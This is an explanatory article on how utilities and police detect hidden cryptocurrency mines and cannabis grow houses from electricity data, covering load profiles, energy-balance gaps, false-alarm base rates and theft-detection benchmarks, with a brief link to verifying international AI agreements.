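# Detecting illicit cryptocurrency mining and cannabis grow operations through power anomalies

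## Why hidden mines and grow rooms show up in electricity data

Cryptocurrency mining and indoor cannabis growing both use electricity to produce something that sells easily. Miners run specialised computers, called mining rigs, which calculate without pause to earn a digital currency such as Bitcoin. Indoor growers use lamps in place of sunlight. Both trades are legal in some places and banned or restricted in others, and operators trying to avoid detection have set up in rural houses, warehouses, empty nursing homes and at least one former shoe factory. A building can hide the machines or plants quite well, but it does much less to hide their electricity use. Utilities and police in many countries have found such sites through meter readings, unexplained losses on the grid and waste heat.

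### Power, energy and the meter

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW) of 1,000 kW each. The power a site draws is called its load. Energy is the total electricity the site uses over time, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 1 kW heater running for ten hours uses 10 kWh, as does a 10 kW machine running for one hour. Household bills usually charge for energy, so two customers can pay the same amount while drawing power in very different patterns. The pattern of a site's load over hours and days is called its load profile.

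*How electricity gets to you*, a page by the Texas-based utility CenterPoint Energy, describes the route from power station to customer. High-voltage transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation, which lowers the voltage and sends the power along medium-voltage distribution lines, also called feeders. Near the customer, a service transformer on a pole or concrete pad lowers the voltage again. For American homes, it lowers it to 120/240 volts, according to the *Illustrated Glossary* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. A short service line connects the transformer to the customer's meter.

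An old-fashioned meter gives one number per reading, typically a month's total. A smart meter sends the utility a reading every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *EnThM* (2026), a paper on detecting energy theft. Half-hourly readings give the utility 1,440 numbers a month instead of one, and together they form the customer's load profile. Some utilities also put a meter on the local transformer to record all the energy delivered to the customers it serves. The utility can then compare that total with the sum of those customers' meter readings, which is called an energy balance.

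### The flat load and the block load

A mining rig earns money only while it calculates, so its owner has good reason to run it day and night, which produces a flat load profile. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, describes the pattern as high, continuous load that barely changes between day and night, whereas load in most commercial buildings varies a good deal. A Chinese patent application, *Mining behavior detection method based on electric power data and storage medium*, flags customers whose consumption fluctuates very little and checks for similar use across the peak, valley and flat periods of the day.

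Large lawful mines don't always have a flat load profile. In Texas they often switch off when power gets expensive. *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025) cites a March 2025 assessment in which the state's main grid operator assumed that miners would fall to about 5% of their maximum load once power cost more than $80.26 per megawatt-hour. *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022) reproduces a week of real load data from Ward County, Texas, in July 2022, which show mines adjusting their demand day after day. A hidden miner who pays a fixed household rate, or pays nothing, saves no money by responding to wholesale prices. A flat profile is therefore probably a better guide to hidden mines than to open ones.

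Cannabis has a different load pattern because the plants need darkness. Growers change the lighting schedule as the plants mature. Seedlings often get light 24 hours a day for two to four weeks, according to E Source, a research firm that advises utilities. Plants in the leafy, vegetative stage commonly get 18 hours. Growers then cut the light to 12 hours to make the plants flower. *Longer Photoperiod Substantially Increases Indoor-Grown Cannabis' Yield and Quality*, an experimental study of lighting schedules, calls this step "almost universal" indoors. When all the lamps in a room switch on and off together, the load rises steeply, stays level for 12 or 18 hours, and then falls steeply.

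Air conditioning and dehumidifiers add to the block. The air conditioning works hardest while the lamps are on, because they give off heat. Plants release water, so growers run dehumidifiers to prevent mould, including during the dark hours. Lighting, climate control and dehumidification together account for 89% of the electricity used in indoor growing, according to *A narrative review on environmental impacts of cannabis cultivation*. In *Energy-intensive indoor cultivation drives the cannabis industry's expanding carbon footprint*, the energy researcher Evan Mills (2025) estimates that a windowless "plant factory" uses about 600 times as much energy per unit of floor area as an ordinary storage warehouse, and about 40 times as much as a hospital. A grower who tells the utility that a rented warehouse holds furniture would therefore struggle to explain its electricity use.

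*Indoor Cannabis Cultivation* (2025), a brief hosted by California's cannabis regulator, describes an attempt to recognise grow operations from their electricity use. The researchers used data from licensed growers and known unlicensed sites to build a reference "signature" that included 12-hour on/off cycles, then tested it on data from the state's utilities.

A grower with several rooms can weaken this signature, though, by lighting them in turn. The energy institute RMI reports that most commercial growers do this and that their load is very flat. Consistent with this, ERS's *Cannabis Cultivator Energy Efficiency Assessments Summary Report* (2020) found that growers in Boulder County, Colorado, used about 13.2 million kWh a year, an average of roughly 1,500 kW, against an average peak of 2,100 kW. Average load was therefore about 72% of peak, compared with 50% for a single room with 12-hour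 lamps and nothing running in the dark. Some of the difference comes from dehumidifiers and other equipment that run around the clock, and some from adding several growers together. A large grow site can thus look rather like a mine, while a house with one or two lit rooms is more likely to keep its block shape.

### Why the operators hide

For miners, the motive is usually the price of electricity. *An approach to targeting cryptocurrency mining loads for energy efficiency enhancement* (Hajiaghapour‐Moghimi, Azimi Hosseini and colleagues, 2022) notes that mining pays best where power is cheap. In many countries, that is because the state holds down the tariff for households or farms, and a miner who passes for a household gets the household rate. *Over UAH 9 million in damages to electricity supply company*, a Ukrainian news report from UNN, describes a man who set up rigs in his house in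 2021 and paid the household rate for almost four years. Police say he also tampered with his meters, and they put his illegal use at about 1.15 million kWh.

Stealing the power is cheaper still. Malaysia's long campaign of raids on miners targets electricity theft rather than mining itself, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). Elsewhere mining itself is illegal, sometimes only in certain areas. In Russia's Irkutsk region, mining is allowed in the northern districts, and Komsomolskaya Pravda's *В Усть-Илимске остановили нелегальное потребление электроэнергии майнинговым центром* describes a mining centre there that operated legally until it ran up debts. The grid company cut it off, and the centre's staff reconnected it without permission. Whether a mine is legal is therefore a separate question from whether its power supply is, since an illegal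 mine can also pay every bill on time.

Cannabis growers hide first from the police and the licensing authority, and second from the utility. Mills (2012), in *The carbon footprint of indoor Cannabis production*, names criminalisation and the pursuit of security among the forces that drove cultivation indoors. Growers who moved inside to avoid being seen by helicopters and neighbours took on an enormous electricity demand that an outdoor field does not have. Legalisation has not ended the hiding. Mills estimated in 2025 that about two-thirds of US production is still illicit, and some growers set up in states with legal markets to supply states without them. Stealing electricity saves illicit growers money and also avoids a huge bill that could expose them.

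### Four signals

The most obvious clue is unusually high metered use. Insurance Journal reported on grow houses in rural Maine, where court documents showed the monthly bill at one address rising from about $300 to nearly $9,000. The average Maine household paid $133.60 a month for 550 kWh in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. At the state's average price of 24.29 cents per kWh, $9,000 buys about 37,000 kWh, or roughly 51 kW of continuous draw. But high use alone doesn't prove that a building hides a mine or grow room. An official of Central Maine Power, the state's largest electric utility, recalled a customer whose consumption rose a hundredfold after a flood because of the heaters and fans used to dry the place out. Maine's public advocate cited heat pumps and electric cars as other possible causes.

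An unusual load profile carries more information, but to see it the utility needs smart-meter readings and a knowledge of what is usual. Households vary widely, and *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) shows eight typical daily load shapes from a single Irish dataset. Some lawful businesses are lookalike loads, meaning that their electricity use resembles that of a hidden site. Cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration all run day and night, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and their meter readings can look like a mine's.

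Hidden operations that steal power also leave a gap in the energy balance. Wires and transformers always lose some energy as heat, which engineers call technical loss. Any further loss is non-technical and comes from theft, faulty meters or errors. Money.bg's *От битови нарушения към криптоферми*, a report on electricity theft in Bulgaria, describes how the distribution company ERM Zapad allows 2–3% for technical loss, treats more serious deviations as possible theft and sends inspectors. The company has uncovered several illegal mines, including one in a village near Slivnitsa with a load of 1.5 to 2 MW.

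The remaining clues are physical. Nearly all the electricity used in a mine or a grow room ends up as heat, and the fans that push the heat outside make noise. Overloaded wiring also heats up, and utility workers in Maine found meters too hot to touch. Police used to look for grow lamps from the street with thermal cameras, until the US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that federal agents needed a warrant to do this to a home. Physical signs are also limited because someone has to be close enough to notice them. Koopmanschap and Barten see seismic and acoustic sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, and don't think they are much use for searching a whole country.

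Theft changes which of these signals work. With a meter bypass, an illegal connection that draws power without passing it through the customer's meter, the utility may see an ordinary household or an empty building. The high metered use and telltale profile disappear from the record to the extent that the thief diverts the power. But the stolen energy still passes through the transformer, so the energy balance shows a gap that an honest customer would not cause. The heat and noise are unchanged. The reconnected mining centre in Irkutsk region is a simple example of such a gap, because the grid company's metering recorded consumption on a line it had already disconnected, where consumption should have been zero.

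A site that generates its own power does not appear in the utility's records. Some illicit growers run diesel generators, which Mills estimates supply 5% of the electricity used in illicit production. These sites can be detected only through physical signs and any trail left by fuel deliveries.

### A worked example of scale

Sacramento's utility used 2,800 kWh a month as a threshold when it picked out homes for the police. Over the 720 hours in a 30-day month, that is an average load of 3.9 kW. One modern mining rig draws about 3.5 kW, so running nonstop for a month it uses 2,520 kWh, which is below the threshold.

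The rig is rarely the only load in the house, however. The average US residential customer used 865 kWh a month in 2024, according to EIA's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025). Adding one rig brings the total to 3,385 kWh, well over the threshold. Grow lamps can exceed it too. Rivero (2025), in *Growing Weed Takes More Energy Than Mining Bitcoin. Can It Go Green?*, mentions the 1,000-watt bulbs that first caught Mills's attention in a California plant nursery. One such lamp on a 12-hour schedule uses 360 kWh a month, so eight of them exceed the threshold even without air conditioning.

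| Load | Average draw | Energy in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average US household, 2024 | 1.2 kW | 865 kWh |
| One 3.5 kW mining rig, always on | 3.5 kW | 2,520 kWh |
| Threshold of 2,800 kWh a month | 3.9 kW | 2,800 kWh |
| Maine grow house with a $9,000 bill | about 51 kW | about 37,000 kWh |
| Bulgarian mine, lower figure | 1,500 kW | 1.08 million kWh |
| Computing site of 10 MW | 10,000 kW | 7.2 million kWh |

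At the bottom of this range, an operation is hard to distinguish from ordinary household use, which varies widely. Customers in Louisiana, with their air conditioning and electric heating, use more than twice as much grid electricity as Californians, so a threshold that singles out odd houses in one state would flag many normal ones in the other. The 10 MW site uses as much electricity as 8,300 average households, so any utility that supplies it would notice. The utility may still not know what the customer is doing with the power, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and lawful data centres can all draw that much.

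These cases interest people who study international agreements on AI because a government that wanted to break a limit on AI training might try to hide a site of about 10 MW, which is roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw. Of the eight proposals for such agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include monitoring of power consumption. One of the five, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the worry that developers could spread training over many smaller clusters, much as growers spread plants over many houses. Utilities have a long record of successes and failures in looking for mines and grow houses, while no inspector has yet had to enforce an agreement on AI.

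## What calculation says a utility can and cannot see

A utility looking for hidden cryptocurrency mines and grow houses can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much energy is missing and how often its suspicions are likely to be wrong. The answers depend heavily on where its meters are and how rare the hidden sites are.

### The energy balance

As a formula, the energy balance is:

*Unexplained energy = energy delivered − sum of customers' meter readings − expected technical loss*

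Suppose a transformer serving 100 homes delivers 100,000 kWh in a 30-day month. The homes' meters record 88,000 kWh, and engineers expect the wires to lose 3,000 kWh as heat. That leaves 9,000 kWh unexplained. Over the month's 720 hours, this averages 12.5 kW, enough to run three modern mining rigs and the fans to cool them.

Because the expected loss is only an estimate, the utility needs some margin before it treats a gap as suspicious. *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) expresses the test as an inequality: the utility suspects theft if the transformer meter records more than the sum of the customers' readings, the technical loss and an allowance for error in that loss. The gap in the illustration would easily count as suspicious, because 6,000 kWh would still be missing even if the true loss were twice what the engineers expected.

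A utility with no meter on the transformer can only run the balance for the whole feeder. If the feeder delivers 3 million kWh a month, the missing 9,000 kWh is 0.3% of the total. If the engineers expect the feeder to lose 4% of its energy and it really loses 5%, their estimate is off by 30,000 kWh, or about 42 kW. That error is more than three times the size of the theft, so the balance can't reveal the theft.

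The smallest theft a utility can detect therefore depends on the level at which it meters its grid. The table extends the comparison to a real network, using figures from *Distribution Loss Factors 2025* (2025), a report by Endeavour Energy, an electricity distributor in New South Wales, Australia.

| Where the utility runs the balance | Average power delivered | Effect of a one-point error in expected loss | Share taken by a 12.5 kW theft |
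|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (illustration) | 139 kW | 1.4 kW | 9% |
| Feeder (illustration) | 4,167 kW | 42 kW | 0.3% |
| Endeavour Energy's whole network, 2023/24 | about 2.1 million kW | about 21,000 kW | 0.0006% |

A meter on the transformer might reveal even one 3.5 kW rig running on stolen power. Malaysia's utility has used transformer meters to search for mines.

Grid operators run the same balance over much larger areas. ERCOT's *UFE Analysis Reports* compare all the generation supplied to the main Texas grid with all the load plus losses. Australia's market operator, AEMO, does this for areas that usually match a whole distribution network. In an example from AEMO's *Calculation and Allocation of Unaccounted for Energy (UFE)* (2022), 100 kWh enters an area, 9 kWh passes on to a neighbouring area and customers account for 90 kWh after an adjustment for losses, which leaves 1 kWh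 unexplained. Both operators then divide the unexplained energy among consumers in the accounts to settle who pays for it, without finding out where it went.

### How well utilities know their own losses

The expected technical loss is usually the least reliable number in the formula. Bariya and Flaspohler (2025), in *Estimating Technical Loss without Power Flows*, put technical loss at around 5% in the United States and much of Western Europe, and cite estimates of well over 20% for many poorer countries. They caution that technical loss is difficult to separate from theft and billing failures without direct measurements. They also estimate that the worst feeder in Accra, Ghana, has a loss rate around 100 times that of the best, so a single citywide allowance would be badly wrong for many feeders.

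Technical loss also changes with the load. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so a feeder loses a larger share of its energy on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners are running, than on a mild night. A fixed allowance, such as the 2–3% the Bulgarian distributor uses, is easy to apply, but the actual loss varies around it.

Endeavour Energy's accounts show how large the uncertainty can be even in a well-metered network. In 2023/24, about 19.1 billion kWh entered the network and the company billed customers for 18.3 billion. It records the difference, 813 million kWh, as its actual loss, so the figure includes any theft. One forecast of the loss was 740 million kWh, which was 73 million too low. Another, calculated from that year's loss factors, was 897 million, which was 84 million too high. Both errors were under 0.5% of the energy distributed, but spread over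 the year they equal constant loads of 8.3 MW and 9.6 MW.

The company assumes that theft equals 0.5% of sales rather than measuring it separately. In 2023/24, that came to about 92 million kWh, or a little over 10 MW on average. In principle, the stolen load of a 10 MW computing site would fit within that amount.

In practice, such a site would be hard to miss on Endeavour's network. It would draw more than twice as much power as the whole feeder in the illustration, so a balance for a feeder or substation would quickly reveal it. If the operator paid for the electricity, Endeavour would also be looking at that customer individually, because it calculates a separate loss factor for every site with a peak demand above 10 MW or consumption above 40 million kWh a year. Hundreds of small thefts are much easier to miss in the whole-network balance than one large one.

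Utilities can also mistake old theft for normal loss. *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* suggests that the utility could calculate technical loss from historical data. But past losses include past theft, unless someone has found and subtracted it. Endeavour's lower forecast for 2023/24 is identical to its actual loss in 2022/23. If a miner had been stealing steadily throughout both years, the theft would be in both figures, and comparing them would show no change.

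One way around this is to estimate technical loss from something other than energy readings. Voltage falls along a line as some of the energy turns into heat, and Bariya and Flaspohler use the size of the drop:

*Share of energy lost ≈ 1 − (voltage at the far end ÷ voltage at the near end)*

For example, a fall from 230 volts to 218.5 volts suggests a loss of about 5%. The formula needs a correction where customers draw power along the line, because the current is then smaller towards the far end. In simulations of two standard test networks, the estimates came close to the true losses. Bariya and Flaspohler also tried the method on readings from plug-in sensors in Accra and got plausible results, but had no true loss figures to check them against.

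### Errors that imitate theft or hide it

Even a perfect loss estimate wouldn't make the balance exact, because the utility also has to know which customers' meters to add up for each transformer, and its records are often wrong. Commonwealth Edison, the utility for the Chicago area, has about 500,000 distribution transformers. According to T&D World's *ComEd Corrects Meter-Transformer Mismatches*, an initial estimate suggested that its records might link 193,000 meters, nearly 5% of its customers, to the wrong transformer. These figures imply an average of about eight customers per transformer, so if the errors fell at random, roughly a third of the transformers would have at least one customer missing from their list.

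If a transformer supplies eight homes and the utility's list omits one, about an eighth of the energy is unaccounted for, which looks like serious theft. The same mistake gives another transformer a surplus of metered energy, because the missing home is on its list instead. Theft can't produce a surplus, so a gap next to a surplus of the same size is probably a clerical error. Blakely and Reno's *Identification and Correction of Errors in Pairing AMI Meters and Transformers* describes a more systematic method, which uses correlations in smart-meter data to find transformers with doubtful customer lists, then regression to work out which customers belong where.

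The readings must also cover the same period. In the illustration with 100 homes, leaving out one day of customer readings would create a false gap of about 2,900 kWh, nearly a third of the theft. Smart meters reduce this problem, though *Identifying Topology of Power Distribution Networks Based on Smart Meter Data* (2016) notes that their clocks may not be perfectly synchronised. A five-minute error hardly matters over a month, but it is a sixth of a half-hour interval and can create false gaps when the load changes quickly.

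Estimated readings can cause larger errors. AEMO warns that the unexplained energy for a single week can change substantially between successive versions of its accounts, as actual readings replace estimates and corrected data replaces faulty data. Its *UFE reporting guidelines consultation final report* lists differences between these versions as the first source of unexplained energy to investigate. A utility that sent out inspectors based on the earliest figures could easily be investigating a gap that later disappeared.

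The American standard for meter accuracy described in *Identifying Topology of Power Distribution Networks Based on Smart Meter Data* allows errors of 0.2% or 0.5%, depending on the class of meter. For 100 homes using 880 kWh each, independent errors of about 0.5% would mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 44 kWh in the total. The error of a single meter on the feeder can't cancel this way. At 0.5% of 3 million kWh, it could reach 15,000 kWh, an average of 21 kW, which would hide the 12.5 kW theft even if the engineers knew the technical loss exactly. Errors in customers' meters don't cancel either if the meters all read slightly low, for example because they are the same ageing model.

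Some lawful loads have no meter. *EnThM* lists street lighting, public infrastructure and advertising displays, for which the utility has to estimate consumption. Endeavour put its unmetered supplies at about 103 million kWh in 2023/24, which is more than its allowance for theft. On one transformer, twenty 100-watt street lamps burning 12 hours a night would use 720 kWh a month. If the utility forgot to count them, it would find a gap nearly as big as an average household's consumption.

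Rooftop solar can shift the balance the other way, making losses look smaller. When a home exports power, its neighbours may use energy that their own meters record but the transformer meter does not. Suppose 20 homes each export 300 kWh in a month and their neighbours use it all. A utility that left out these exports would underestimate the energy entering the area by 6,000 kWh, so a theft of 9,000 kWh would look like one of 3,000 kWh. The utility therefore has to add solar exports to the energy delivered when it calculates the balance.

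Solar also makes the technical loss harder to predict. Endeavour raised its estimate of losses in the low-voltage network from 1.12% for 2024/25 to 1.93% for 2025/26, and says growth in solar generation could be the reason. That change of about 0.8 percentage points is close to the one-point error in the table, so an error of that size is realistic.

AEMO's balance is sometimes negative, meaning that customers' adjusted readings add up to more than the energy that entered the area. Theft can't cause this, so there must be some other error. A balance close to zero is therefore weak evidence that nobody is stealing, because such an error may be offsetting theft.

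### Why most alarms can be false

Operators who pay for all their electricity leave no gap in the energy balance. To find them, a utility or police force has to look for suspicious consumption, which is difficult because nearly all customers are innocent.

As an illustration, take 100,000 homes of which 100 are grow houses, so the base rate is 0.1%. A screen based on electricity use catches 80% of the grow houses and wrongly flags only 1% of the other homes. Most people would call that a good test. It flags 80 grow houses, but 1% of the remaining 99,900 homes is 999. Investigators would have 1,079 addresses to look into, and about 7% of them would be grow houses. In general:

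*Hit rate = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)*

Here *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of hidden sites that the screen catches and *f* is the share of other sites that it wrongly flags. The same screen gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Grow houses among 100,000 homes (illustration) | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
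| 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% |

A detection method that works well where theft is common may be nearly useless elsewhere. Non-technical loss, which includes theft, varies enormously between countries. *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets* (2016) cites estimates of up to 40% of distributed electricity in countries such as Brazil, India, Malaysia and Lebanon. A utility there would start with far better odds of finding theft than one in a country where theft is rare.

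Reducing false alarms can raise the hit rate more than catching more grow houses does. If the screen in the illustration caught all 100 grow houses, the hit rate would rise from 7% to only 9%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 14%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects intruders in computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate was the factor limiting its performance.

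Published results can obscure how many of a method's alarms would be false. *EnThM* reports that its method caught 99.88% of altered readings and wrongly flagged 0.25% of genuine ones, in a test with 500 altered readings among 2,075,259. Those rates imply about 499 correct alarms and 5,187 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms would be correct. The data cover one household for 47 months, which works out to between three and four false alarms a day. The paper nevertheless reports an F1 score of 99.79%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered readings caught, and here it would be about 16%. The published figure is close to what the method would score if altered and genuine readings were equally common.

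A utility can tolerate being wrong 13 times out of 14 if checking an address only means looking at a business licence or comparing a few more months of data. That error rate is much harder to accept if the check means sending police to the door, as the false alarms recorded in Sacramento and British Columbia show. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in computer security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

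### Combining signals

The usual remedy is to put the flagged sites through a second test. Suppose it keeps 90% of the grow houses and only 10% of the false alarms. Of the 80 grow houses, 72 remain, along with about 100 innocent homes. The number of addresses to investigate falls from 1,079 to 172, and the share that are grow houses rises from 7% to 42%. The second test misses eight grow houses, in addition to the 20 that the first screen missed.

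Odds make it easier to see why this works so well. Before any test, the odds that a given home is a grow house are 1 to 999. The screen flags 80% of grow houses and 1% of other homes, so a flag multiplies the odds by 80. The second filter passes 90% of the flagged grow houses and 10% of the other flagged homes, so passing it multiplies the odds by nine. The odds are then 720 to 999, which is a 42% chance that the home is a grow house. Passing another filter of the same quality would multiply the odds by nine again and raise the chance to 87%.

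The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent among grow houses and among innocent homes. For example, an innocent home that fails one test must be no more likely than other innocent homes to fail the next. This is often false. A house with a heated indoor pool uses a lot of electricity and also gives off a lot of heat, so if its meter reading looks suspicious, its thermal image will tend to look suspicious too. Suppose the second filter removes 90% of innocent homes in general but only 40% of those that the screen has already flagged. It then leaves 72 grow houses and 599 innocent homes, so the hit rate is 11% instead of the 42% that an investigator who assumed independence would expect.

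Repeating a test has the same weakness. A cold-storage warehouse that looks like a mine in January will still look like one in February, so the second alarm adds very little evidence. Repeating the test is more useful for ruling out temporary causes, such as the heaters and fans that dried out the flooded property in Maine.

It is better to combine signals whose errors have different causes. Unusual habits can make an honest customer's load profile look suspicious, but they don't create a gap in the energy balance, which depends on meters, records and loss estimates. *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (2020) combines customers' readings with the weather and the unexplained loss in their area. Its model gives high scores to customers who use little electricity in hot weather while the unexplained loss rises. In a field trial in Hangzhou, China, inspectors confirmed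 theft by 3 of the 20 customers it flagged.

*A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) uses another approach, which is to look for a customer whose load profile moves with the missing energy. Most of the methods tested became less consistent at ranking thieves among the top 20 suspects when the number of customers per metered area increased from 30 to 98.

These signals still share some causes of error. A faulty meter that records too little makes its owner's consumption look suspiciously low and also opens a gap in the energy balance, so both signals falsely suggest theft. A meter bypass can hide real theft, because a grower who bypasses the meter and passes one test based on its readings will probably pass the others. Requiring a site to fail several such tests would make this grower harder to catch. To find the site, the utility would have to treat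 a gap at the transformer as grounds for an inspection even when every customer's readings look normal.

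## Tests of detection methods on meter data and in inspection campaigns

Researchers test theft detection mainly in the laboratory and in inspection campaigns. In the laboratory, they run a method on stored meter readings and compare its alarms with a list of real or simulated thieves. In a campaign, the method picks the addresses and technicians check the meters. Laboratory figures usually look far better. *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for IIoT Smart Metering Networks* (Lazim and Ali, 2025) lists eight tests on unusual electricity consumption, four of which have a stated accuracy, ranging from 90% to 99.6%. At a Spanish utility that uses machine learning to choose its inspections, the best campaign among customers with a contract found a problem at 36% of addresses. Accuracy and hit rate are different measures, but that explains only part of the difference.

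Nearly all of this research is about electricity theft, in which a bypassed meter records too little use. A miner who pays for electricity has high recorded use, so a method that detects theft well could give that miner a low score.

### Ways to pick a suspect

The simplest method is a fixed rule. Naturgy, which supplies electricity to about 4 million customers in Spain, used to send technicians to customers whose meters had recorded no consumption for several months. *Bridging the Gap between Energy Consumption and Distribution through Non-Technical Loss Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2019) reports that this often failed because the company couldn't tell theft from an empty house in a shrinking village or a summer apartment. *Non-Technical Losses Reduction by Improving the Inspections Accuracy in a Power Utility* describes the success rate of zero-consumption inspections at Endesa, another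 large Spanish utility, as low. Naturgy did better when it revisited customers it had already caught, because some of them stole again, but this method can't find new thieves.

*New Methods To Detect Non-Technical Losses On Power Utilities* describes a simple algorithm that detects drastic drops in consumption and was tested on real Endesa customers.

Comparing a customer with similar customers accounts for what is normal for a place and a type of home. Suppose flats on the same tariff in one town average 300 kWh a month and one flat uses 60. Its ratio to the average is 0.2, which is suspicious even though 60 kWh alone might not be. The utility can also divide a customer's consumption over the last six months by that of the previous six to find a sudden fall, or compare the shape of the customer's year with everyone else's. Coma-Puig and Carmona describe a customer whose total is only somewhat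 low but whose monthly pattern doesn't follow the usual summer and winter peaks. A mine that runs at the same rate all year might also stand out in this comparison, even if its operator pays the bills.

A supervised classifier is trained on past inspections. For each customer that technicians visited, the utility records the result and builds a profile of the customer as of the month of the visit. The profile includes consumption ratios like those above, along with the town, the meter and any earlier visits. An algorithm then finds combinations of these features that separate visits where technicians found a problem from the rest. Naturgy's system uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The model then scores current customers, and the company visits those with the highest scores, within limits such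 as the workload of local technicians. The results of these visits become training data for the next model.

Unsupervised methods need no inspection results. Many use clustering, which groups customers with similar consumption so that those who fit no group stand out. Many honest customers also have unusual consumption, so some researchers also use the energy balance. *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers Using Mean Shift Data Mining* (2019) applies the balance to two distribution lines. It treats the large unexplained loss on one line as theft and ignores the unexplained loss on the other because that loss is less than 10% of the line's technical loss.

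Jene-Vinuesa, Aragues-Penalba and Sumper (2024), in *Comprehensive Data-Driven Framework for Detecting and Classifying Non-Technical Distribution Losses*, also start from the energy balance, which they use to plot the missing energy over time. A classifier trained on real cases then labels the type of fraud, such as meter tampering or a direct connection to the grid, with a weighted F1 score of 0.859. That is a good score for sorting thefts into types, an easier task than finding them among thousands of customers. A separate unsupervised model detects the thefts.

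### The Chinese benchmark

State Grid Corporation of China has released daily consumption data for 42,372 customers from January 2014 to October 2016, with 3,615 of them (8.5%) labeled as thieves. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2018) used the data in *Wide and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Electricity-Theft Detection* to test a neural network with two parts. According to the summary in *EnThM*, the deep part detects the regular rhythm of normal consumption and its absence in theft, while the wide part captures broader features of a customer's use. Zheng and colleagues argued that earlier methods detected theft poorly because most treated a customer's readings as a one-dimensional series.

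The dataset has since become a standard benchmark. *CTGAN–ENN Resampling for Imbalanced Electricity Theft Detection* (Radeef, Yussof and colleagues, 2026) lists nine studies from 2020 to 2026 that used it, and criticises one for relying solely on accuracy, which is misleading when thieves are rare. A program that classified every customer in the dataset as honest would be 91.5% accurate but detect no theft.

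An older test shows that a detector can have high accuracy and still miss most irregular customers. Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017), in *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, cite a neural network, trained on data from about 22,000 customers, that was 87% accurate but caught only 29% of the irregular customers in its test set. The published rates imply that about 15% of that set were irregular, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have been about 85% accurate.

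Radeef and colleagues report more informative measures for their own method. They divided the customers into training, validation and test groups, calculated 84 features from each customer's readings and kept the 50 most useful. To make up for the shortage of thieves, they used a generative model to add artificial ones to the training data. They also removed honest customers from the training data if their nearest neighbours were mostly thieves. Of the five classifiers they trained, XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, did best overall. A relatively elaborate neural network with an attention mechanism did badly on customers outside the training group.

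XGBoost had an AUC of 0.908, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen thief above a randomly chosen honest customer about 91% of the time. It was less accurate at flagging individual suspects, catching 69% of the thieves in the test group. Its F1 score of 0.54 implies that about 45% of the customers it flagged were thieves. At those rates, running it on the whole dataset would flag about 5,600 customers, of whom roughly 3,100 would be honest. If thieves were only 1% of customers, the same error rates would mean that about 8% of flagged customers were thieves.

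Even these results may be slightly inflated. Radeef and colleagues used a file whose missing readings had already been filled in using data from similar customers before they separated the test group, so some information from test customers could have reached the training data. Rahaman and Idris (2026), in *A stacking ensemble with Pareto optimization for scalable electricity theft detection*, guard against this by splitting the customers first and fitting every later step to the training group alone. They also warn that missing readings can be related to fraud, in which case filling the gaps may remove some of the evidence.

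The benchmark has only one reading a day, although *PrivEdge* (2026) describes the readings as hourly. A daily total can't show whether lamps ran for 12 hours or computers ran all night. The labels mark theft but not how the stolen electricity was used. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method would recognise a cryptocurrency mine or grow house.

### Forged readings in EnThM

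*EnThM* reported a low false alarm rate, but it would still have meant about ten false alarms for every correct one. The test involved no real theft. The researchers inserted forged values at random into one household's readings, taking them from a dataset on cyber attacks and faults in power transmission systems. That dataset includes short circuits and false data meant to keep operators from seeing the system's true state.

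The method averages the household's recent readings with those from the same period a year earlier, treating high and low readings separately. It uses these averages to set upper and lower limits for the next reading and flags any reading outside them. In the paper's worked example, the limits are 2.1 and 15.5 amps and the forged reading is 25, which is easy to catch. But a thief normally wants the meter to record too little, and a reading of 6 amps in place of 12 would fall well within those limits.

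The published overall accuracy of 99.61% also conflicts with the method's success rates on forged readings (99.88%) and genuine ones (99.75%), because it must lie between them.

### Unauthorised mining at a Brazilian university

None of these tests measures how well a method finds cryptocurrency mines. In one early measured case of unauthorised mining, staff at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro discovered it through the computer network instead of the electricity supply. In *Crypto-Hotwire*, Coutinho, Pires and colleagues (2021) classified 144 of the university's security notifications from January and February 2018 as illegal mining. A script produced six or seven notifications on most days, probably about the same few computers, and the researchers estimated that about three machines were mining.

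The university received some warnings from partner institutions and government agencies. It also monitored its own traffic for contact with mining pools, which combine the computing power of many miners and share out the earnings. Staff then searched the files and browsing histories on the suspect machines. One user had left his login details on a computer, which let investigators work out when each mining session had started and ended. On 24 January, staff reinstalled some machines and the mining stopped, but it resumed the next day.

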